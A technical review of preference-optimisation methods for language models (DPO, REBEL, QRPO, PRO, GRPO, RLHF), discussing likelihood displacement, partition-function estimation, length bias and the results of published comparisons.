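In practice, training can reduce the loss while the preferred responses become less likely on average. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiments trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

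The cause is how a model represents words. It scores each possible next word by multiplying a vector for its current internal state by a vector for the word. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the internal state along the difference between their two vectors. Suppose the vectors have two components, the first standing for negation, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). A step along the difference, (−1, 1), changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, which is the goal of DPO, but the negative meaning they share has cancelled out, and "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. Razin and colleagues extend this analysis to longer responses and show that displacement gets worse as the model's internal representations of the two responses become more similar.

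They also found pairs of two good responses in safety training. They had instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. If only one answer was a refusal, it was labelled as preferred. Otherwise, a small reward model chose between them. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to teach refusal, but it lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

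An absolute reward label would have identified both refusals as good. Knowing only the gap between their rewards helps less, because the theory also covers REBEL's squared error on reward gaps, which means that this loss can cause displacement too. A target gap near zero would, however, weaken the update on two similar refusals.

However, knowing the absolute quality of the responses might not have been enough for the bad pairs. When the researchers trained only on pairs in which *both* answers complied with the unsafe request, the refusal rate also fell. Lowering the probability of two harmful answers is correct, but it doesn't determine whether that probability moves to refusals or to other harmful answers. A loss with an absolute target for each of the two answers wouldn't determine this either.

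A developer can also avoid the problem without scores. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar by their measure, and DPO trained on those pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response also stopped the refusal rate from falling, but raised it less. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tended to be the least similar, so the filter favored pairs that differ in absolute quality, which makes up for labels that don't record it.

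It is less clear how often displacement does harm in ordinary chat training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probability of preferred responses also falls on test data, and attributes this to the similarity between preferred and rejected responses, which is common because of how developers generate preference datasets. But DPO has improved general instruction-following in many projects, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign in that setting.

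### Why a pointwise loss needs the partition function

A pointwise loss trains on one response at a time. With scores, the obvious choice is to regress the implicit reward on its value under the optimal policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{point}}=\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2.$$

Each training step raises the probability of a response that is below its target and lowers the probability of one that is above it, regardless of what happens to other responses. But DPO needs two responses to cancel $Z(x)$, so here the developer has to know its value. Leaving $Z(x)$ out sets the threshold to zero. In the four-response example, the loss would then train the model to multiply the probability of A by 55, B by 20 and C by 2.7 and to leave D unchanged, which would require the probabilities to sum to 8.96 rather than 1.

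The partition function is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses from the reference policy, so a developer could estimate it by sampling. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, show why this usually fails. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the estimated $\log Z$ from $n$ samples is about

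$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}{n}}$$

when $n$ is large. With $\sigma=\beta$, 172 samples reduce it to 0.1. With $\sigma=1$ and the common setting of $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate takes about $e^{100}$ samples, a number with 44 digits. The exponential makes the average depend on responses about ten standard deviations better than usual, and the reference policy would write one of those roughly once in $10^{23}$ attempts.

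Pass/fail rewards are an exception. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the reference policy passes with probability $p$, then $Z=1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}$. The developer can estimate $p$ by counting passes, unless they are so rare that none turns up.

An error in $Z$ also matters less in on-policy training, where the model learns from its own fresh responses. *DISA* (2026) uses the pointwise loss with an estimate of $\log Z$ that stays fixed during training. If the estimate is exact, the optimal policy is the only minimum, whichever policy supplied the responses. If it is off by a constant for each prompt, the optimal policy is still a stationary point of on-policy training. The error pushes every response to a prompt in the same direction, and these pushes cancel on average because the probabilities must sum to one. With a fixed dataset they don't cancel, and the target probability is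 wrong for every training response.

### Ranking responses against the reference policy

Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating $Z$ by changing the reward. Their method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), replaces each score with the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher:

$$R_q(x,y)=P_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big).$$

A response at the median gets 0.5 and one in the top tenth gets at least 0.9. If scores are continuous, the reference policy's own responses have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, for the same reason that a tenth of all exam candidates are always in the top tenth. This holds for every prompt and every scorer, so the partition function is a simple integral:

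$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1).$$

The QRPO loss is the pointwise loss above with $R_q$ in place of $r$ and $Z_q$ in place of $Z$. Before training, the developer samples reference responses to each prompt and scores them. Training then runs on a fixed dataset, as in DPO.

Suppose the four responses in the pairs from the start of the discussion, scored (9, 8) and (3, 2), all answer the same prompt. Five reference responses score 1, 2.5, 5, 6 and 8.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the threshold $\beta\log Z_q$ is 0.77.

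| Score | Rank $R_q$ | Rank minus threshold | Target change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 10 times higher |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 1.4 times higher |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.37 | 40 times lower |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.57 | 300 times lower |

QRPO raises the probability of both good responses and lowers that of both bad ones. But five samples give only a rough estimate of a response's rank. If the true rank is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of 0.18, so the response scored 8 could easily have ended up below the threshold.

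QRPO recovers only part of what DPO discards, because it keeps each reward only as a rank among the reference policy's responses and loses the raw magnitude. A response scored 90 would have the same rank as the one scored 9, and if the best reference response had scored 7 instead of 8.5, the responses scored 9 and 8 would also have had equal ranks. A developer can transform the ranks to follow another distribution, such as a normal distribution, and still calculate $Z$ exactly, but this doesn't restore the original distances between rewards.

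A response's rank is also the probability that it wins or ties a comparison with a random response from the reference policy. People could therefore estimate the rank by comparing each response with samples from that policy, without scoring anything. DPO loses absolute quality because it compares two training responses only with each other. Comparing them with a common baseline would preserve much of that information.

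### The same scorer for DPO, REBEL and QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues tested three ways to use one scorer's output. They trained DPO only on which response scored higher, REBEL on the gap between the scores, and QRPO on the ranks. They also trained SimPO on the same labels as DPO.

The researchers trained 225 models with each method. Of these, 216 covered every combination of two starting models, two chat datasets, six ways of preparing the responses and nine hyperparameter settings, and the other nine were for a programming task. The reward model ArmoRM scored the chat responses, except that GPT-4's grades determined the original UltraFeedback pairs. They picked each method's best model by ArmoRM reward on validation prompts. The next table gives those models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, first with the correction for length and then without.

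| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 / 53.7 | 49.2 / 49.6 | 46.3 / 45.5 | 50.6 / 56.5 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 / 34.3 | 47.0 / 39.2 | 39.5 / 37.8 | 49.8 / 65.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 / 49.8 | 44.0 / 49.9 | 40.7 / 46.5 | 44.4 / 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 / 39.0 | 38.8 / 34.8 | 31.5 / 35.5 | 38.8 / 36.7 |

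Training on the score gap alone did not reliably improve on DPO. On the length-controlled measure, REBEL was 0.1 points ahead of DPO in one case and up to 7.3 points behind in the other three. In NVIDIA's experiment, the squared loss on score gaps also did worse than DPO.

QRPO beat DPO in three of the four cases on that measure and tied the fourth. With Mistral, though, its uncorrected win rate was lower than DPO's on both datasets. Its largest lead over DPO was 10.4 points, with Llama on UltraFeedback, but SimPO beat DPO by 7.6 points there with binary labels, so QRPO's lead is weaker evidence for the value of reward levels than it seems. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so differences of two or three points may be partly luck.

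The settings of the winning models raise a more basic doubt. With $\beta=0.1$, QRPO worked as designed on a preference dataset, making chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. But the best chat results came from much smaller values, and for $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.01 QRPO lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, as DPO often does. This happens because only the top 5% of the reference policy's responses are above the threshold at $\beta=0.01$, and fewer than 1% are at 0.001.

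The best Llama model on Magpie-Air used $\beta=0.0003$ and a single reference response per prompt. With one reference response, the rank can only be 0 or 1. At the start of training, a response that beats the reference is 0.002 below its target and one that loses is 0.998 above its target, so losing responses are pushed about 400 times as strongly. The model learned almost entirely by avoiding responses that had lost one comparison. QRPO's lead in this setting is therefore weak evidence for the value of numerical scores, and it can't be due to raising the probability of both responses in a good pair. Matrenok and colleagues warn that in this regime nothing controls where the probability goes, and that their models improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply.

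More reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference policy. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, because nearly all the training responses ranked near the top.

The programming task is a better test of whether absolute quality matters, because the reward is the share of a LeetCode problem's test cases that a solution passes, and a randomly chosen pair may contain two poor solutions. The researchers sampled 20 solutions for each problem. They paired these at random for DPO, SimPO and REBEL, and used the same 20 as QRPO's reference set. The table gives the average share of test cases passed on the test problems, with the standard deviation over three rounds of sampling from the same model.

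| Method | Test cases passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% ± 0.5 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 18.8% ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 |

QRPO came first again, and DPO again beat REBEL despite knowing less about the scores. The lead of 2.5 points over DPO is fragile, however. The test set has only about 114 problems, and on a validation set of the same size DPO passed 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%. (The researchers used the validation set to choose the models, which makes the test figures the fairer comparison.)

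### Length bias from binary labels

Matrenok and colleagues also argue that turning scores into labels makes models favour long answers. They took responses from the best Llama model for each method on Magpie-Air and compared their lengths with their implicit rewards. They measured each length relative to the reference responses to the same prompt, since some prompts call for long answers. Longer responses tended to have higher implicit rewards with DPO and SimPO, but not with REBEL or QRPO. SimPO wrote shorter answers than DPO on average, but its link between length and implicit reward was just as strong.

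Their explanation is that ArmoRM's training had made its scores resistant to length bias, and that binary labels lost this protection. Near ties could produce this effect, because a small remaining bias towards length would decide which response is labelled as preferred. DPO would give those labels full weight, whereas REBEL's tiny target gaps would barely move the model.

This would be a cost of dropping the gap, since REBEL doesn't use the level either. But the QRPO model in this comparison used a single reference response, so its training signal was binary too. Binary signals therefore don't always produce length bias, and the difference may come from the loss or the settings of the winning models. The Llama result on UltraFeedback also suggests that QRPO can favour longer responses. Its win rate there fell from 65.6% to 49.8% after length correction, by far the largest drop in the table.

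Guo and colleagues report related evidence from Anthropic's dialogue data, where the labels didn't come from ArmoRM. As they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model with DPO, its responses grew much longer and its win rate fell. A modified loss kept both steady on the same binary labels, which again suggests that the DPO loss caused the problem.

### Pointwise losses without scores

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) found in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that pointwise losses did worse than pairwise ones with binary labels. They compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT), which push the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately. Each method got the same initial fine-tuning and a similar search for good settings. The result suggests that training on one response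 at a time is not an advantage in itself.

With Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. With Llama 8B, the Arena-Hard win rates were 19.0% to 21.5% for the pairwise methods and 13.5% to 17.3% for the pointwise ones. If the eight results were shuffled at random, every pairwise method would beat every pointwise method one time in 70. With a 3B Llama model the results were mixed, and on an easier summarisation task nearly all the methods won over 90% of comparisons.

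Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste part of a model's capacity. A pairwise loss depends only on the gaps between the implicit rewards for a prompt, so it doesn't push the model to raise or lower them all together. A pointwise loss keeps making such shifts even after the ranking is right, which leaves less capacity for harder examples. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones no method does well, so the difference appears on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

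These results aren't evidence against QRPO, because its targets come from scores. A pointwise loss on binary labels treats every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. It would push the response scored 8 down because its rival scored 9, and push the response scored 3 up because its rival scored 2. The comparison does show that the pointwise form has a disadvantage, which the information about absolute quality has to outweigh.

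Guo and colleagues instead repair DPO from within, and their starting point is a neat piece of algebra. Let $p$ be the probability that the first response wins. Since $\log\sigma(h)-\log\sigma(-h)=h$, the loss for a pair splits into two parts:

$$-p\log\sigma(h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-h)=-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)h\;-\;\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(h)+\log\sigma(-h)\big].$$

The part with $p$ is linear in $h$, which is a difference of two implicit rewards. Averaged over all pairs, it therefore multiplies each response's implicit reward by its win rate minus one half. This makes it a pointwise signal, and a developer could replace the win rate with a score. The part in brackets doesn't depend on the labels. It is smallest at $h=0$ and keeps the model close to the reference policy.

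The bracketed part would determine all the probabilities if it were calculated over every possible pair of responses. DPO calculates it only over the labelled pairs, where shifting both log probabilities by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the probabilities are underdetermined. Proximalized preference optimization (PRO) remedies this by combining all the unlabelled responses to a prompt into a single artificial one, whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses. That total is tiny for long texts, so the artificial response stays near its reference probability and gives the others a nearly fixed point of comparison.

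For pairwise labels, one version of PRO is equivalent to DPO with added comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the artificial one. These assumed ties, rather than the data, therefore set the level. The version for scores doesn't recover the level either, because it subtracts the average score of the labelled responses to the same prompt. Scores of (9, 8) and (3, 2) both become (0.5, −0.5). With four responses per prompt, the average is a better baseline, but it still depends on which responses the dataset contains.

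Tests with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback show how much the anchor and the scores each contribute. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, TruthfulQA checks whether it repeats common misconceptions, and ARC and GPQA consist of science questions.

| Method | Training data per prompt | ARC | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One labelled pair | 61.8 | 19.2 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
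| PRO | One labelled pair | 61.3 | 29.0 | 43.8 | 32.6 |
| PRO | Two scored responses | 59.5 | 29.3 | 45.9 | 30.8 |
| PRO | Four scored responses | 59.5 | 29.4 | 49.5 | 32.8 |

The anchor, which uses no scores, raised IFEval by ten points and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.4% to 20.2%. Replacing the label with the scores of two responses helped on TruthfulQA and hurt on ARC and GPQA. Scoring two more responses per prompt added 3.6 points on TruthfulQA and 2.0 on GPQA, but GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the gain there could be due to chance.

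## Whether reinforcement learning's results show that scalar rewards carry more

QRPO and PRO use scores to train on a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning also trains on scores, and it often beats DPO. But the two approaches usually differ in four ways, so reinforcement learning's better results may not come from scalar rewards carrying more information than preference labels.

| | Standard DPO | Typical reinforcement learning |
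|---|---|---|
| Form of the reward | Which of two responses is better | A number for each response |
| Separate reward model | None | One, unless a program checks the answers |
| Source of the responses | A fixed dataset | The model in training |
| Responses per prompt | Two | Often 8 or 16 |

A win for reinforcement learning supports scalar rewards only if the form of the reward caused it.

### Scores that come from comparisons

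A reward model trained on comparisons adds no preference information beyond those comparisons and the knowledge and assumptions built into it before that training. A developer who downloads a reward model trained on other people's comparisons gains information, but could also use that model to label pairs for DPO.

Two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning, can still produce a better policy than DPO from the same labels. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show when this happens in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. The table gives their results for unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

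| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both models can express the same reward gaps | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat RLHF |
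| No | No, and one model can express more than the other | Either can win |

When only the policy model is too limited to represent the best policy, RLHF does better because it first learns the true reward and then finds the policy that maximises it. DPO instead fits win probabilities, which can make it favour the wrong response, as in Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example. When only the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, RLHF loses information that DPO would have kept.

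Online DPO's advantage comes from comparing responses its current policy is likely to generate, so it fits the reward most closely where accuracy matters most. It also receives new labels that two-stage training doesn't, so the advantage isn't due to the loss function alone.

Shi and colleagues think a limited policy model is the more common problem in practice, even though reward models are often smaller than the policies they train. (OpenAI's InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.) They think this because a policy writes one token at a time, which also explains why DPO can need more data.

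### A simple reward with a complicated policy

In their construction, a response consists of two tokens, $y$ and then $\omega$, and its reward is

$$r^*(y,\omega)=\beta\,\mathbf{r}^\top\psi(y)+\beta\,\psi_1(y,\omega).$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of $d$ features of the text so far, and $\psi_1$ is the first of them. The vector $\mathbf{r}$ has $d$ entries, but only $k$ are nonzero, so the reward is sparse. A reward model has to learn only $\mathbf{r}$ to score the first token.

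A policy has a harder job, because it chooses the first token before the second exists. It has to allow for how the response is likely to continue, so the quantity it needs for the first token is

$$\mathbf{r}^\top\psi(y)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|y)}\exp\big(\psi_1(y,\omega)\big).$$

The second term depends on the reference policy and can involve all $d$ features.

Suppose two opening words are equally good in themselves, and let $\beta=1$. The reference policy writes an ending worth 2 in 10% of cases after the first word and 50% of cases after the second. All other endings are worth 0. The extra term is $\log(0.9+0.1e^2)=0.49$ for the first word and 1.43 for the second. The optimal policy therefore favours the second word by a factor of about 2.6 relative to the reference policy, though the reward model doesn't need to represent these probabilities or the resulting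 preference.

Shi and colleagues compare how accurately each method learns from $n$ comparisons when given the right parameters for the second token. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. A practical method that penalises large parameters keeps the reward model's error to at most order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of relevant features. An exhaustive search for those features improves this bound to $k\log d/n$.

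If 10 of 10,000 features matter, an error of 0.1 takes about 9,200 comparisons with the practical method and at least 100,000 with DPO, ignoring constants. The advantage shrinks as the data grow, because the practical method's error bound falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, more slowly than DPO's bound. An error of 0.01 takes about 920,000 comparisons with the practical method and at least a million with DPO. For smaller errors, only the exhaustive search has a proven advantage.

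This saving comes from the prior assumption that the reward is sparse, not from extra information in the scores. A reward model can use that assumption easily, but DPO can't. The complicated term needs no labels in this setting, since it depends only on the reference policy and on a part of the reward that both methods already know. Two-stage training computes it by generating responses during reinforcement learning, which takes more computation but fewer labels than estimating it from comparisons, as DPO has to.

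To test this, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two answers is better and which is safer. With few comparisons, a separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a separate reward model is robust to flipped labels, but the experiment tested the learned rewards, not the policies they would produce.

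In another experiment, they gave reinforcement learning and online DPO the same true reward function and let both generate fresh responses. Reinforcement learning's lead grew as they scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4, but both methods had the same information. Online DPO trained on exact win probabilities computed from the rewards, and these soft labels contain the size of the reward gap. The reinforcement learning method used a squared error on reward gaps, much like REBEL's. The difference between the two methods probably comes from the flat ends of the logistic function.

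### Bounds that depend on the number of parameters

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods when the reward is linear in $d_R$ features and the policy's log probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, apart from normalisation. With $n$ comparisons, the statistical part of the shortfall is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

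These expressions treat the exponential dependence on the reward range as a constant. Nika and colleagues measure the shortfall in plain reward, without the KL penalty, so each method's bound also includes a term that grows with $\beta$. RLHF can remove this term by setting $\beta$ to zero, but DPO can't, because its statistical error would become infinite. The best $\beta$ for DPO is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a shortfall of the same order. The two bounds then differ only in the number of parameters. If the reward has 100 parameters and the policy 10,000, DPO needs 100 times as many comparisons to get the same bound.

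The comparison can also favour DPO. If the true reward isn't linear, RLHF's bound includes an error term that more data can't remove. DPO can reduce the corresponding error by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows, if its policy model is flexible enough.

Nika and colleagues also suggest that when the two dimensions are equal, RLHF does better with little data and DPO does better with a lot. This difference may come from the proofs rather than the methods. If both methods use the same features, and the policy model can represent the reference policy, they minimise the same loss over the same set of reward gaps. They therefore arrive at the same policy for the same $\beta$, whatever the number of comparisons. The claim about small datasets applies when there are fewer comparisons than parameters, which is usual for language models. But the rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so a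 bound above 1 guarantees nothing.

### How GRPO treats scores

When a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning needs no reward model. The usual algorithm for such tasks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the current model writes a group of $G$ responses, and the checker gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage,

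$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO also limits how far a probability can move in one update and usually adds a KL penalty.

When GRPO uses a group of two responses, the mean lies halfway between their rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap. The better response is therefore one standard deviation above the mean, so its advantage is 1, and the other's is −1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the advantage then depends only on which response scored higher. The scores (9, 8) and (9, 2) produce the same training signal, as they do in DPO.

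Larger groups preserve more of the information in scalar rewards. If four responses score 9, 8, 3 and 2, GRPO gives them advantages of 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15. It raises the probability of both good responses and lowers that of both bad ones, which DPO can't do from the pairs (9, 8) and (3, 2). GRPO also keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within the group.

But GRPO discards the overall scale of the scores. Scores of 5.9, 5.8, 5.3 and 5.2 produce the same four advantages, although much less depends on which response the model gives. GRPO can therefore undervalue an important prompt, as DPO does in Whitfill and Slocum's medical example. Vojnovic and Yun show that omitting the division by the standard deviation restores the reward term of ordinary RLHF. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. A success for standard GRPO is weak evidence for the value of full numerical scores, because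 the algorithm doesn't use all the information in them.

### The cost of ties

With pass/fail rewards, the main cost of using pairs comes from ties. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ responses get the same reward with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that when every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 10%, this happens to 82% of pairs but only 19% of groups of 16.

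That comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of pairs, because a group of 16 requires eight times as many responses as one pair. The next table also shows how often eight separate pairs would all be tied.

| Success rate | One pair tied | Eight pairs all tied | Group of 16 all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 58% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 82% | 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 90% | 45% | 44% |
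| 1% | 98% | 85% | 85% |

For hard problems, then, almost all of the larger group's reduction in ties comes from generating more responses. Grouping them also allows a single success to be contrasted with 15 failures instead of one. A developer who uses DPO can also avoid most ties by generating 16 responses and pairing a pass with a fail, which works for 81% of prompts at a 10% success rate.

Ties are common with real problems. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect, because some problems are too easy for the model and others are too hard.

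Group size also affects how much weight each prompt gets. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. On average over random groups of 16, a problem with a 10% success rate gets about 53% of the weight of one with a 50% success rate. With groups of two, it gets 36%. Training on pairs therefore gives hard problems less weight, apart from any difference in noise.

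Bay and Yearick calculate how many responses a group needs to achieve 95% of the average update that an unlimited group would give. A problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses, and one with a 5% success rate needs 69. A fixed group size is therefore likely to be too small for the hardest problems or larger than necessary for the others.

### Groups of two against groups of sixteen

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, tested whether GRPO needs large groups. They trained three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Models trained with groups of two achieved 98.1% of the average performance of those trained with groups of 16. Their training used 12.5% of the rollouts (150,000 generated responses instead of 1.2 million) and 21% of the time.

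The 98.1% is a share of the final score, which includes what the models could do before training. Averaged over the five training runs and the five benchmarks, groups of two kept about 94% of the *improvement* in accuracy, which is still a small loss given how much they save. The share ranged from 85%, for a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, to slightly over 100%.

Wu and colleagues explain this result by noting that GRPO contrasts correct responses with incorrect ones, and that a pair gives an unbiased estimate of this contrast. The estimate from one pair is noisy, but a developer can compensate by putting more prompts in each batch. In a longer run where they also replaced tied pairs with new ones, the model trained on pairs scored higher than the one trained on groups of 16 and took less time to train.

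"It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO" likens GRPO to DPO because both methods make a better response more likely and a worse one less likely. But DPO updates a pair less strongly as the implicit reward gap between its responses grows, whereas GRPO assigns the same starting advantages to every new pair with one correct and one incorrect response. GRPO also needs the model to keep generating new responses.

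Every reward in this study was pass or fail, which is its main limitation on the question of scalar rewards. The result shows that pairs can be enough when rewards don't differ by degree. The study didn't test graded scores, where a group of two would discard the size of the gap between rewards and might lose much more. Wu and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work.

### Comparing DPO and GRPO on fresh responses

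The most informative experiments let DPO train on fresh responses too. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often they updated the response-generating copy of the model with the latest weights. Offline DPO never updates this copy, online DPO updates it after every training step, and semi-online DPO updates it every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

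Lanchantin and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and chat. For mathematics, a program checked each answer, and each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. GRPO trained on the raw scores, while DPO trained only on which response scored best and which scored worst. The table gives accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and results on two chat benchmarks with GPT-4o as judge.

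| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
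| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO, which changes the source of the responses but not the kind of label, raised Math500 by 5.0 points, AlpacaEval 2 by 23.4 and Arena-Hard by 12.2. Moving from online DPO to GRPO made much less difference. Math500 fell by 0.6 points, which is within the sampling error, AlpacaEval 2 fell by 3.7 and Arena-Hard rose by 3.9. With an older version of GPT-4 as judge, online DPO scored higher than GRPO on both chat benchmarks, 83.1 to 75.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 60.1 to 55.0 on Arena-Hard.

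The chat results are the better test of scalar rewards because the scores there were graded. Lanchantin and colleagues define the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation, so GRPO also used the sizes of the gaps between scores. Online DPO still won three of the four chat comparisons. If those sizes added much useful information, GRPO should have clearly outperformed DPO.

The comparison calls for some caution because the scores still helped DPO indirectly, by determining which two responses formed each pair. The two methods also used different KL penalties, and the study covers only one starting model. The error estimates for mathematics come from repeated sampling of answers, so they don't show how much the results would vary across training runs. Even so, chance is unlikely to have hidden an advantage from scores as large as the advantage from fresh responses.

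Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether DPO loses anything by using only two responses. On the mathematics task, they replaced the single random pair with every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response, and averaged the DPO losses. This made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss. For GRPO, raising the group size from 4 to 8 improved the Math500 score from 55.7% to 58.1%, but a group size of 12 gave 57.6%.

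Semi-online DPO did about as well as the fully online version, and it lets the model write responses for many training steps in parallel. But updating the copy every 100 steps was too unstable for chat, and DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly until the researchers adjusted the optimiser.

### Other comparisons

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a larger advantage for reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 58.0% with a version of GRPO and 49.1% with offline DPO. GRPO trained on fresh responses, with four per prompt, and used no KL penalty, so the nine-point difference can't be attributed to the form of the reward. Imitating correct solutions reached 54.4%, which suggests that the fixed pairs were a poor source of training data.

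The advantage also disappeared on harder problems. On the MATH benchmark, all five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of each other, and GRPO came fourth. Li's comparison has no GRPO results for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so it doesn't show whether the gap on GSM8K persists at larger sizes.

Some evidence favours GRPO even when DPO also uses fresh responses. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models to reason before answering chat prompts. They used the same reward model with online DPO, GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate network to predict rewards. GRPO performed best overall. All three methods used fresh responses, so those can't explain GRPO's lead, but the methods also differ in their losses and in how many responses they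 use. The reward model was trained on human preferences, so the result doesn't show that people's comparisons lack information that their ratings would supply.

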